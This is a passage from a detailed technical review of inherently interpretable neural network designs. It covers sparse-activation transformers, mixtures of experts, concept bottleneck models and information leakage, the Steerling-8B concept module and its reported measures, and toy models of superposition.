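where x is the vector from the stream and V_in and V_out are matrices of weights. The main model has five layers, a stream with 256 entries, and 32 times as many neurons in each MLP, which makes 8,192. Only 8 of them can fire on a token, about one in a thousand. The output of the MLP is then a sum of at most eight known vectors, one for each active neuron. Korznikov and colleagues trained the model on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. They intended it mainly as a testbed for tools such as sparse autoencoders, where researchers normally can't check the answer.

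The main model's interpretation score of 0.866 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.82 to 0.91. Besides the ordinary models of equal loss and equal width, Korznikov and colleagues scored a much narrower one:

| Model | Neurons per MLP | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, narrowest | 256 | 0.565 |
| Ordinary, same loss | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Ordinary, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 0.866 |

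Among the ordinary models, a 32-fold increase in width raised the score by only 0.1. Each score is an average over 100 neurons. GPT-4o-mini described each neuron from its top examples, then sorted 20 new passages into active and inactive, ten of which activated the neuron. Korznikov and colleagues chose the active passages in proportion to activation strength, so the test is less informative about weak activations.

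They also looked at 20 random neurons by hand, including their medium and weak activations, and found a specific concept for each. One fires on planning verbs, another on the moral at the end of a story, and another on loud noises. The concepts fit less well at low activation. For example, a neuron in the fourth layer fires most strongly on the colon or dash before a surprise, as in "something they had never seen before:". At a tenth of its peak activation, it fires on the first word of a sentence about how foolish it was to throw a telephone away.

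### How few neurons a prediction needs

Readable neurons are more useful if a person can follow how they combine. Korznikov and colleagues took the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", which the model continues with "eat" with a probability of 0.98, and searched for a small circuit of neurons that would reproduce this prediction. Two ratios describe a circuit's quality:

F = P(eat) with only the circuit's neurons / P(eat) in the full model,

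C = P(eat) without the circuit's neurons / P(eat) in the full model.

A perfect circuit has F = 1 and C = 0. A circuit of 11 neurons had F = 0.96 and C = 0.20. Removing 11 random neurons instead left the probability almost unchanged.

The circuit is easy to follow. Some neurons in the first layer fire on "for", "something" and "to". Others in the first two layers respond to a character's name and to signs of hunger, and later ones promote "eat". When Korznikov and colleagues set the hunger neuron to minus five times its normal activation, "eat" and "ate" became much less likely, as the neuron's description predicted, and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely.

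They repeated the search for 15 more prompts. In 15 of the 16 cases, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached an F of 0.95, and the median size was 12. The values of C were less consistent. For a prompt in which a girl "looked in the" mirror, three neurons were enough for an F of 0.96, but "mirror" kept 90% of its probability when they were removed. Other neurons could evidently produce the same word, so studying only those three would have missed most of the mechanism.

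The prompts were also easy, with a probability of at least 0.8 for the expected word. If each word of the "eat" prompt is one token, at most 400 neuron firings occur in the whole model (five layers × eight neurons × ten tokens), so the search for a circuit starts with few candidates. Korznikov and colleagues give no circuit sizes for their ordinary models, so it is unclear how much smaller the limit makes a circuit. The count also covers only MLP neurons, although attention has to carry the information about hunger along the sentence.

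### The price in width

To measure the trade-off between width and sparsity, Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and limits. If M is the number of MLP neurons for each entry of the stream and K is the number that may fire, the loss on new stories was approximately

L = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015).

According to this formula, doubling the width M lowers the loss by about 2.6%, and halving the number of active neurons K raises it by about 1%. To keep the loss constant, M has to grow in proportion to K^(−0.4). Reducing K from 64 to 8 therefore requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide, which Korznikov and colleagues consider a moderate increase.

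But that example starts from a layer that is already sparse. The ordinary model with the same loss as the main model has an MLP only one-eighth as wide. If we count all 1,024 of its neurons as active, the formula gives a similar answer, since going from 1,024 active neurons to 8 would require about seven times the width. Making the neurons readable in this small model therefore took about eight times as many MLP weights as in the ordinary model.

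Very wide layers also waste neurons. A neuron outside the top K outputs zero, so back-propagation doesn't change its weights on that token. A neuron that never enters the top K is never trained. Every 1,000 steps, the researchers checked for neurons that hardly ever fired and gave them new random weights. Even so, 3.5% of the neurons in the main model were dead, meaning they fired less than once per million tokens. With twice the width and the same limit of 8, the share was 22.9%. Recovering performance by adding width may therefore become harder where the limit is strictest.

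### Sparse experts

The Sparse Transformer calculates 8,192 sums for every token in each layer and then discards all but eight. A mixture of experts avoids much of this work by dividing the MLP into many smaller networks, called experts, and running only the few that a router selects for each token. Many of the largest language models use this design to save computing time, so a form of sparse activation is already common in networks that nobody designed to be interpretable.

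Sparse activation at least seems to make neurons somewhat easier to interpret. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared expert neurons with those of ordinary MLPs by k-sparse probing, which tests how well a simple classifier can detect a concept from only k neurons. They conclude that expert neurons are consistently less polysemantic, and that the gap widens as the router selects fewer experts. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) likewise reports less superposition than in dense models with the same number of parameters, whether one counts all parameters or only the active ones. However, probing can show that one neuron is enough to detect French text, but the same neuron may also respond to things the probe didn't test.

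Herbst and colleagues then studied whole experts instead of single neurons, using automated interpretation to describe hundreds of them. Most specialised in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, rather than covering a broad subject such as biology or simply responding to particular tokens. If this holds up, the unit that stands for one thing may be a group of neurons that the router switches on together.

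Other designers have changed the experts to make single neurons easier to interpret. MoE-X, the model in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025), treats a mixture of experts as one wide MLP. If a layer has eight experts with 1,000 neurons each and the router selects two, the layer is equivalent to an MLP with 8,000 neurons in which the 6,000 from the unselected experts are set to zero. MoE-X adds sparsity within each expert and a router that favors the experts with the fewest active neurons. The paper claims better perplexity than GPT-2 and better interpretability than sparse autoencoders, but GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is a weak baseline. Gao and colleagues describe two other designs, MONET and MxD, which build hundreds of thousands of tiny experts from a compact set of shared weights. They warn that with so many experts the router may rarely use some of them, much as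 a strict TopK rule leaves neurons dead.

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, reduced each expert to a single neuron. For an input z, the layer computes

Σᵢ gᵢ · w_out,ᵢ (w_in,ᵢ · z),

where w_in,ᵢ and w_out,ᵢ are the input and output weights of neuron i, and only eight of the gating weights gᵢ are non-zero. (The full layer adds up several such sums.) Each neuron corresponds to a pair of scores from two separate lists, so to choose among 10,000 neurons the gate needs to calculate only 200 scores. There is no activation function. Adding ReLU raised perplexity from 18.2 to 21.1.

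With this design, Schug's models had lower perplexity than ordinary models given the same amount of computation. This held at all four compute budgets tested, in experiments with models of up to 4 billion parameters. Limiting activity can thus improve a model if it frees computation for more neurons. However, the comparison measures computation in arithmetic operations rather than time, and current chips are much better at dense calculations.

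The design's effect on single neurons is less clear, because Schug interprets the eight active neurons as a set. In a four-layer model trained on TinyStories, the set for "dog" resembled those for "kitten", "bunny" and "mouse", and names had sets similar to those for pronouns. But the nearest neighbours of the set for "wore" had no apparent connection with it. Schug also tested whether the sets affect simple associations, such as a turtle being slow. Replacing the gating weights with those from a sentence about a different noun only moderately shifted the prediction towards that noun's adjective. These results suggest that similar sets have similar functions, but they are also compatible with a code in which each neuron belongs to many unrelated sets.

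Researchers can also limit a network's connections instead of its activity, by setting most of its weights to zero. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a neuron in such a model whose sum is high on speech verbs such as "whispered" and very low on "is" and "are". The neuron's GELU function turns strongly negative sums into almost zero, so only the speech verbs have much effect on the output, although the sum appears to carry two meanings. Gao and colleagues note that sparse weights run inefficiently on current hardware and that the method is hard to scale.

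### What happens in larger models

The designs with the strictest limits have the smallest tests:

| Design | Limit on activity | Largest model examined for interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| SoLU | none, but weak activations shrink | 64 layers, 50 billion parameters |
| TopK language model | 64 of 2,048 | 24 layers, about 1 billion parameters |
| Schug's single-neuron experts | 8 in each sum | 4 layers, children's stories |
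| Sparse Transformer | 8 of 8,192 | 5 layers, children's stories |

SoLU is the only one of the four that researchers have tested on a model with tens of billions of parameters, and its advantage was smallest there. Results from small models can therefore be a poor guide to larger ones, although a hard limit might not fail in the same way, since SoLU allowed weak activations to survive. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that their neurons respond to surface patterns, characters' states and simple story conventions, and that abstract reasoning and knowledge of the world are beyond a model the size of theirs. It may be easier to give a neuron to a concept such as "loud noise" than to whatever a large model uses to follow a legal argument.

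Their formula for width and sparsity also comes from one small dataset and one stream size. Korznikov and colleagues take encouragement from mixtures of experts, which routinely make MLPs 8 to 64 times wider without a proportional increase in computation, a range that includes the eightfold increase their own model needed. Nobody has yet combined mixtures of experts with a limit as strict as eight active neurons at scale and then checked what single neurons mean.

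Even if every neuron had one meaning, a person would have a great many to read. The Sparse Transformer has 40,960 MLP neurons for children's stories alone. Elhage and colleagues made the same point about GPT-3's millions of neurons, and argued that a complete list of their meanings would still need further structure to support conclusions about the whole model. Circuits reduce the number of neurons to read for a single prediction, but *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that in existing language models a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many for a person to interpret easily.

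## What happens when hidden units are tied to named concepts?

With sparse activation, someone still has to interpret thousands of neurons after training. The alternative is to choose the concepts first and train one unit to match each, so that every unit has a name before training begins. But a unit can match its concept closely and still carry information beyond that concept. Researchers call this leakage, and they disagree about whether a model should have any.

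### Concepts between the picture and the answer

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020. Suppose the task is to name the species of a bird in a photograph. One network, the concept encoder g, takes the picture x and gives every concept on a fixed list, such as "black wings" or "hooked beak", a number between 0 and 1. A second network, the label predictor f, receives only these numbers and predicts the species. As Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, explains, training uses two losses. Their weighted sum is

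L = L_task(f(g(x)), y) + λL_concept(g(x), c),

where y is the correct species, c is the list of true concept labels (1 for present, 0 for absent), and λ sets how much the concepts count.

In joint training, the two networks minimise this sum together. In sequential training, the encoder learns the concepts first, and the predictor then learns from the encoder's outputs. In independent training, the predictor learns from the true concept labels and receives the encoder's outputs only after training.

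The design lets a person correct a concept by hand. If the encoder gives "hooked beak" a value of 0.2 and a birdwatcher can see the hook, she can change the value to 1, and the predictor recalculates the species. This helps when a concept is easier to recognise than the final answer. An expert can also give hints this way, for example by telling a medical model that an X-ray shows bone spurs. Correction also tests the model. If accuracy rises as people correct more concepts, the predictor is probably using the concepts much as people would.

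Concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin published in the same year, names the axes of an existing hidden layer instead of adding a bottleneck. It replaces the activations h with

z = QᵀW(h − μ),

where μ is the average activation, W is a matrix that makes the coordinates uncorrelated and gives them equal variance, and Q is a rotation. The coordinates stay uncorrelated under any rotation, so training can choose one in which the examples of each concept strongly activate one particular axis. Bau and colleagues had shown that a random rotation destroys most of a layer's concept detectors, and whitening looks for a rotation that creates them. The remaining axes have no names but still affect the prediction.

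### How a concept unit passes on the species

Suppose two species, A and B, both have black wings, and the "black wings" unit outputs 0.91 for every A and 0.93 for every B. A person reading the layer sees a confident and correct "yes" in both cases. But the predictor can still tell the species apart perfectly, for example by calculating 100(ĉ − 0.92), where ĉ is the unit's output. The result is −1 for A and +1 for B.

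If the two species are equally common, the true concept carries no information about which one is in the picture, while the unit's output carries one bit. Espinosa Zarlenga calls this task leakage and defines it as I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), where I is the mutual information, Ĉ the unit's output, C the true concept and Y the answer. In inter-concept leakage, the extra information is about another concept.

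In the same example, a true label can lead to a wrong prediction. If the birdwatcher confirms that the wings are black by setting the unit to 1, the formula gives +8, and the predictor now predicts B with full confidence, even if the bird is an A.

Joint training encourages leakage directly, because the task loss falls when the encoder puts extra information about the species in the decimals. But an encoder that learns only the concepts can leak too. Its ideal output is the probability of black wings given the picture, which can differ between species, for instance because B usually perches in better light. The predictor can learn to use this difference in sequential training, but not in independent training, where it learns only from zeros and ones. Rounding the outputs to 0 or 1 would also remove the decimals, but it would discard the encoder's uncertainty about difficult pictures.

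According to Espinosa Zarlenga, two studies from 2021 exposed the problem. Margeloiu and colleagues examined concept encoders with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an output. They found that a unit could predict its concept accurately while also relying on features other than those that show the concept. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that a label predictor can use continuous concept outputs to get information about other concepts or the task itself. In 2025, Raman and colleagues added that such outputs may not depend on the part of the picture where the concept appears.

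Almudévar, Hernández Lobato and Ortega draw the most sweeping conclusion in a 2026 paper titled *There was never a bottleneck in concept bottleneck models*. They argue that the concept loss rewards a unit for containing its concept, but no part of the loss penalises the unit for containing anything else. Accurate concept predictions are therefore no evidence that the layer keeps other information out. Even a layer with only a few hundred units can hold extra information, because each unit outputs a continuous number, which can encode much more than a yes or no.

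### When the list of concepts is incomplete

Espinosa Zarlenga nevertheless defends some leakage, because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. The picture then contains information about the answer that the concepts don't, so I(Y; X | C) > 0. If two equally common species share every concept on the list, a strict bottleneck can't get more than half of these birds right on average, however good its encoder is. Experts can't easily foresee every concept that a future task will need, and labelling more of them is expensive. Lists generated by language models don't solve the problem, since models built on them still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. In his own experiment on bird photographs, shortening the list did more damage to models that limit leakage.

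Some designers therefore give the predictor a side channel. In a hybrid concept bottleneck model, the predictor receives the concept outputs and a residual z, a set of unlabelled numbers that training fills with whatever helps the prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds well to correction. He proposes two conditions for this. Sufficiency means that z contains all the information about the answer that is in the picture but not in the concepts. Localisation means that whatever a named concept contributes to the answer is in its own unit and not in z. To encourage benign leakage, he adds to the training objective the task loss the model would have if somebody corrected every concept.

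He is right that critics often call leaky models uninterpretable without giving a measure that could prove them wrong. He accepts that leaked information may help a model learn shortcuts (patterns that predict the answer in the training data but fail elsewhere), though he sees this as a problem of deep networks in general. He also argues, less convincingly, that with an incomplete list of concepts even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. But a strict bottleneck's prediction depends only on the concept values, so a person can trace it completely, even when it is wrong. An incomplete list limits such a model's accuracy, but the concepts still fully explain its predictions.

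### Correcting some concepts but not others

A person who oversees a model with hundreds of concepts will seldom check them all. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, studied what happens when someone corrects only a few. They write R(S) for the average task loss after setting the concepts in a group S to their true values and leaving z unchanged. The harm is then

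η(S) = R(S) − R(∅),

where ∅ means no corrections. If it is positive, true information has made the predictions worse.

They proved that correcting a concept can still increase the error when localisation holds but sufficiency holds only approximately. For any error rate p below one half, there is a case in which localisation holds exactly, sufficiency fails by only the binary entropy of p (0.08 bits if p is 1%), and correcting the concept raises the expected squared error by any chosen amount. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are. The harm is unbounded only because squared error is, whereas an error rate can't exceed 100%.

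This probably happens because the predictor learns to use the concepts and the residual together, and so adjusts for the encoder's usual mistakes. Suppose the encoder misses red wings when the bird is in shadow, and the residual z records the shadow. The predictor learns that "no red wings, in shadow" often means a red-winged species. If someone then corrects the concept to "red wings", the predictor receives a combination that was rare in training, and its prediction may get worse.

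Verghese and colleagues tested this on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with labels for 312 concepts. They made 80 lists of 50 concepts, trained hybrid models on each list, and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With ordinary training, correcting all 50 concepts increased the loss by an average of 0.0198. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss added to the training, it decreased the loss by an average of 0.0019. But in 91.2% of the orders, the loss rose above its starting value at some point.

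They then added a penalty on every single correction that makes things worse,

L_mono = E[max(ℓ(S ∪ {i}) − ℓ(S), 0)],

where ℓ(S) is the task loss on one example after correcting the concepts in S, i is the next concept to correct, and E is the average over examples and randomly chosen corrections. The share of harmful orders fell to 51.4%. Accuracy on the species was about 78% with all three kinds of training, but the average squared error of the concept predictions went from 0.141 with ordinary training to 0.156 with Espinosa Zarlenga's loss and 0.146 with both additions.

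The 91.2% figure counts any rise in the average loss, however small, so it sounds worse than it is. The worst rise along the way averaged 0.0054 before the penalty and 0.0004 after it. The direction of the effect matters more here than its size. Harm was greater for lists that left out more of the relevant information, and real lists usually leave out a lot. Even with the penalty, a person who stops halfway through the corrections can't be sure they have helped.

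### Naming 33,732 concepts automatically

These experiments used at most a few hundred concepts. Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs, has 33,732. It is a diffusion model that learns to fill in masked tokens and writes text in blocks of 64 tokens. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built it, and all the figures below are the developers' own.

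The developers wanted to annotate 1.5 trillion tokens of text, which was too much for people to label, so Madsen and colleagues had a language model, Mistral Small, write short tags for 44 million passages. This produced 14 million different tags, which they grouped by meaning into 80,000 clusters. They discarded about 17,000 clusters that Mistral Small rated as incoherent, had the model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. A smaller network then learned to assign the resulting concepts to new text and labelled about 11 billion passages. Nearly all the labels are topics, but about 80 describe tone. Science accounts for 38% of the concepts.

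The labels fit their passages less well at each step. Mistral Small rated the fit on a scale from 1 (absent) through 3 (moderately present) to 5 (central). The original tags averaged 3.62, the concepts derived from them 3.50, and the smaller network's labels 2.94. The same model had also written the tags and filtered and named the clusters. People rated matched samples about 0.4 points higher than the model did, but the samples for the tags and the derived concepts had only 50 passages each.

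Madsen and colleagues also tested whether people find the names meaningful. For each concept c, they listed the words w with the highest lift,

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w).

For example, a word that appears in 2% of passages about Mediterranean cooking but only 0.01% of all passages has a lift of 200. Nine people saw the lists for 100 concepts, named each list, and rated how recognisable the concept was. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of the responses, a borderline one in 27%, and mostly noise in 17%.

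Eight people then rated names for 34 of these concepts from 1 to 5, without knowing where each name came from. The automatic names averaged 3.98 and the human ones 3.50. Names for similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, so the raters were not simply approving anything plausible. The human writers had an advantage because they had seen the word lists that the raters used, while Mistral Small had named the clusters from their tags.

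This is good evidence that automatic naming works, though the ratings cover only one concept in a thousand. But the study covers only the list of concepts. The participants never saw when Steerling's units were active, so we can't tell from their ratings whether the unit called "Mediterranean cuisine" responds to Mediterranean cuisine.

### What passes through the concept module

Steerling's transformer produces a vector h of 4,096 numbers for each token. In an ordinary language model, h would go straight to the output layer, which gives every possible token a score, called a logit. Steerling has a concept module in between, which splits h into three parts:

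h̄ = k̂ + û + ε, with k̂ = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ, û = Σⱼ uⱼUⱼ and ε = h − k̂ − û.

Here kᵢ is the activation of known concept i, a number between 0 and 1, and Kᵢ is the direction that training has learned for it. The uⱼ and Uⱼ are the same for about 101,000 unknown concepts, which have no labels during training. The residual ε is whatever remains. Because the output layer is linear, the logit of a token y is exactly the sum of three contributions,

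ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y,

where W_y contains the output weights for y. For any token the model produces, a person can list the concepts that raised or lowered its logit. After a later stage of training, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts are active at a time, so the list stays short.

However, substituting the definition of ε into the first equation gives h̄ = h, so after training the output layer receives exactly the vector it would have received without the module. The module rewrites h as a sum but removes nothing from it, so it isn't a bottleneck in the strict sense. It works more like the side channel of a hybrid model, except that here the residual restores everything the concepts miss. If someone changes a concept's activation and the model recalculates ε, the two changes cancel and the output stays the same. Correcting a concept changes the output only if ε is held fixed.

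What the module changes is training. Madsen and colleagues randomly drop part of the residual, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, so the model can't rely on it completely. For much of the training, they also replace some of the predicted concepts with the automatic labels. They add up four losses:

- The language-modelling loss measures how well the model predicts masked tokens.
- The concept loss compares the known activations with the labels.
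- The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between û and what remains of h after subtracting the labelled concepts.
- The independence loss penalises linear correlation between k̂ and û.

The labels apply to whole passages, so the concept loss has to combine a concept's activations kₜ at different tokens into one probability, 1 − Πₜ(1 − kₜ). For example, activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give 0.64. One strong activation anywhere in the passage is enough to make the probability high. But 100 activations of 0.03 give 0.95, so a unit can match its label without responding strongly to any particular word.

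The module comes after all the transformer's layers, which have no named units, and this limits what it can explain. If the model answers a sum with "17", the module might show that a concept for arithmetic raised the logit of "17", but not how the model added the numbers. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and write that they don't claim the entire model is understandable.

They do claim that the module avoids superposition because each concept has its own direction. But about 135,000 directions can't all be at right angles in 4,096 dimensions, so they have to overlap, like the three colours in two neurons.

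### Four measures of interpretability

Madsen and colleagues report four measures after each stage of training:

| Measure | Better if | Pretraining | Mid-training | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | lower | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution | higher | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Known concept alignment (1 to 5) | higher | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

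Two of the measures are training losses calculated on new text, and the reconstruction loss trains the model to do well on a third, concept contribution. Good values on these measures therefore show that the model learned what it was trained to do. The same kind of circularity weakens other evidence for target patterns.

A concept loss of 0.002 is also not very informative by itself, since it is small mainly because almost every concept is absent from almost every passage. In a test on 597,000 passages, the labelling network assigned about eight of the 33,732 concepts to each passage. A module that ignored the text and gave every concept the corresponding average probability, about 0.00025, would have a loss of about 0.0023.

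Concept contribution is the share of the logit that doesn't come from the residual:

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|).

Unknown concepts count as much as known ones, so the measure can't show how much of a prediction the named concepts explain. These three invented cases illustrate the problem:

| Known | Unknown | Residual | Total logit | Concept contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
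| 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.875 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.875 |
| 5.0 | −5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.91 |

Known concepts provide most of the logit in the first row and very little in the second, but the concept contribution score is the same. In the third row, the known and unknown concepts cancel out and the residual accounts for the entire logit, yet the score is higher than in the other two. Since the reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to fill in whatever the known ones leave out, the score could approach 1 even if the known concepts contributed almost nothing. A separate score for the known concepts would be much more informative, but it isn't one of the four measures.

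Known concept alignment is better evidence. Mistral Small rates how well a concept's name matches the tokens whose logits the concept's direction Kᵢ raises most. Pretraining doesn't directly reward this match, so the score of 3.73 out of 5 is encouraging. The later scores are less independent because, during mid-training, the developers added the directions of chosen concepts to the hidden state and rewarded the model for predicting words with a high lift for those concepts, which is close to what the measure tests. However, the score rose by only 0.04, so this didn't inflate it much.

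None of the measures would detect leakage within a named unit, such as a "sports" unit that also encodes gender, an example Madsen and colleagues give. Such a unit could still have a low concept loss and point to sporting words. The independence loss compares the known concepts as a whole with the unknown ones, so it would miss information shared between two named units. It also detects only linear relationships. For example, if a number is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, it is uncorrelated with its square, even though it completely determines the square.

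The developers warn that relying on predicted concepts during training allows the language-modelling loss to put extra information into them, a problem known as leakage, so they replace some of the predictions with the labels. They lowered the share replaced from 100% to 50% during pretraining and to zero by the end of mid-training. This is reasonable because the model has no labels when people use it, but it also removes the main protection against leakage.

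The independence loss rose from 1.546 to 2.863 after instruction tuning, which is a further reason for caution. Madsen and colleagues write that the loss decreased, but these figures come from their own table. The instruction-tuned version, which most people would use, therefore has the greatest overlap between known and unknown concepts.

Steering is a more practical test. The developers added the directions of 72 randomly chosen concepts to the hidden state, one at a time, and a language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 for containing the concept and for quality. After pretraining, the harmonic mean of the two average ratings was 1.02. Naming and describing the concept in the prompt scored 1.16, because the text was much more fluent. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the developers added them. The named directions do affect the text, but they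 were about as effective as prompting only after special training in the next stage raised the steering score to 1.15.

### What the concepts cost

Madsen and colleagues argue that making models interpretable with the concept module increases their loss by a small, fixed amount that doesn't grow with model size. They trained small diffusion models and small autoregressive models, which predict tokens one at a time from left to right, with and without the module over a thousandfold range of computation. For each type, they fitted a power law, L ∝ C^α, to the lowest loss L reached with a given amount of computation C. The module changed α from −0.060 to −0.070 in autoregressive models and from −0.053 to −0.072 in diffusion models.

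Models with the module had a more negative exponent, meaning that their loss fell faster with size, and they would eventually overtake ordinary models if that trend held. The developers suggest that the fall looks steep because the module probably raised the loss of the smallest models. The list of concepts has the same length whatever the size of the model, so the module made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models but makes up only 4% in Steerling. The study therefore gives no sign of a growing penalty, but it doesn't show precisely how large the penalty is at 8 billion parameters.

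Another reason to expect only a small loss in performance is that the residual lets all information through. When the developers removed it in models with about a billion parameters, concept contribution rose to 1 by definition, but performance dropped so much that they put it back. Even with three unknown concepts for every known one, a stricter bottleneck noticeably reduced performance. The favourable exponents apply to the design with the residual.

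Madsen and colleagues also report that all four measures of interpretability improve with computation in the small models. Larger models did better on the concept and independence losses, while more training text mainly improved known concept alignment. From these trends they predicted Steerling's scores:

| Measure | Predicted from computation | Predicted from size and data | Steerling |
|---|---|---|---|
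| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.550 |
| Concept contribution | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment | 3.870 | 3.967 | 3.770 |

Steerling's developers emphasise that its independence loss is better than predicted, but this is true only of the prediction from computation. The formula with separate terms for size and data fitted the small models considerably better (it explained 94% of the variance, compared with 75%), and by that prediction the loss is about two and a half times too high. Steerling's figures also come from after mid-training, by which time the developers had changed the independence loss to fix a problem in the first run.

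That run is a partial counterexample to steady improvement. Concept contribution rose from 0.62 to 0.85 during pretraining, but known concept alignment peaked near 4 in the first third and then fell, and the independence loss rose sharply in the last third. The developers blame the training schedule, which masked too many tokens while relying more and more on predicted concepts. They may well be right, but the problem had not appeared in the small models.

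The comparison with other models of similar size gives a rough idea of the total cost. The table shows average scores, in per cent, before and after instruction tuning:

| Model | Base model, seven tests | Instruction-tuned, six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
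| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling's base model scores 6.2 points below the average of the other six models. That is about 11% lower, close to the 10% that Madsen and colleagues mention. They point out that the others used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Steerling beats the two weakest models but is 8 to 16 points behind the other four, none of which is newer than 2025.

Instruction tuning widened the gap between Steerling and the five models that have both scores from 5.7 to 11.8 points, although the two sets of tests are different. The gap with LLaDA, the most similar model because it is also a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, grew from 10 to 21 points.

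These gaps can't be attributed to the concepts alone, because Steerling was also trained on less text, and its developers found that the pretraining data contained too little mathematics and code. The fairest comparison would be with an ordinary diffusion model of the same size, trained on the same text with the same amount of computation. Madsen and colleagues made that kind of comparison for their small models, but the table includes no such model for Steerling.

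## Why can a network fit the pattern and still hide its features?

A concept unit can match its label and still carry other information, a problem called leakage. Patterns without labels can fail in a similar way. The activations take the intended form, but features share units or remain in activity that nobody examines. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, widening a layer helps if it has too few neurons, but not if a later step in the network restores what the pattern suppressed.

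### More useful features than neurons

In a small case from *Toy Models of Superposition*, with two features and a single hidden number h, we can calculate when overlap lowers the loss. Each feature is present with probability p and, when present, has a random value between 0 and 1. The network must recover both values, x₁ and x₂, from h, and the loss is the sum of the two squared errors.

The network can store only the first feature, h = x₁, and always guess the average value of the second. The expected loss is then the variance of x₂, p/3 − p²/4. It can instead store both features in opposite directions, h = x₁ − x₂, and read them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). This recovers both values exactly unless both features are present. If their values are 0.8 and 0.3, the network recovers 0.5 and 0, so each answer is wrong by the smaller value, 0.3. The expected loss is p²/3.

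| p | Loss with one feature stored | Loss with both stored |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.098 | 0.270 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |

Overlap is better whenever p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, storing both features is better even if an error on the second counts only 6% as much as an error on the first. When Elhage and colleagues trained such networks with different levels of rarity and importance, the best arrangement changed abruptly at a boundary, as they expected from their calculations.

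The hidden number in this example has no activation function, so it isn't a neuron in the strict sense. In another experiment, they put a ReLU on the hidden layer and gave it five neurons for ten features of decreasing importance. They trained 1,000 networks for each of the solutions they show and kept the one with the lowest loss:

| How often each feature is present | What the five neurons store |
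|---|---|
| 50% or more | one feature each |
| 20% to 50% | three neurons have one feature each, and the other two share three |
| 5% to 8% | eight features, with every neuron polysemantic |
| 4% or less | one feature for each pair of neurons |

Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so the last arrangement has room for all ten features.

A target pattern can't add capacity to a layer. In these toy models, penalizing the hidden layer's total activation removes superposition but increases the loss. Elhage and colleagues interpret the penalty as eliminating features below a certain importance. Someone who inspected the layer afterwards would find clean neurons and no sign of the eliminated features.

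A related experiment helps explain why strong activations mislead raters. Networks with 40 neurons learned to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were moderately rare, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for a few others. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations come from its main feature, and the other features show up only when it activates weakly.

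In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) asked whether training can find a readable solution without raising the loss. They generated 512 features, compressed them into 64 numbers with a random matrix, and trained a network with one hidden layer to recover the originals. About eight features were present at a time. To score a neuron, they activated each feature alone and divided the neuron's largest response by the sum of all its responses. A neuron that responds with 3 to one feature, 1 to another and 0 to the rest scores 0.75. They called a neuron monosemantic if it scored above 0.999.

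With 1,024 neurons, networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. In the most interpretable network, 503 of the 512 features each had exactly one monosemantic neuron. At low learning rates, many neurons fired for a large share of the features. When neurons are plentiful, the two kinds of solution may have the same loss, and which one training finds depends on details such as the learning rate.

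Jermyn and colleagues noticed that the monosemantic neurons had negative biases. A negative bias filters out interference by keeping a neuron inactive unless its input is strong enough. They therefore started training with biases of about −1 and let them drift slowly towards zero during the first half of training. The networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with about the same loss as before. A well-chosen penalty on the activations worked about as well.

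The effect on the loss depended on the number of neurons. With 16 to 128 neurons, the loss was the same with or without the negative starting biases. With 256 to 512, the more readable networks had a slightly higher loss, and with more than 512, when every feature could have its own neuron, they had a lower one. Jermyn and colleagues also write that they can make networks more monosemantic without increasing the loss, even with fewer neurons than features. That matches their results for the narrowest layers but not for those with 256 and 384 neurons.

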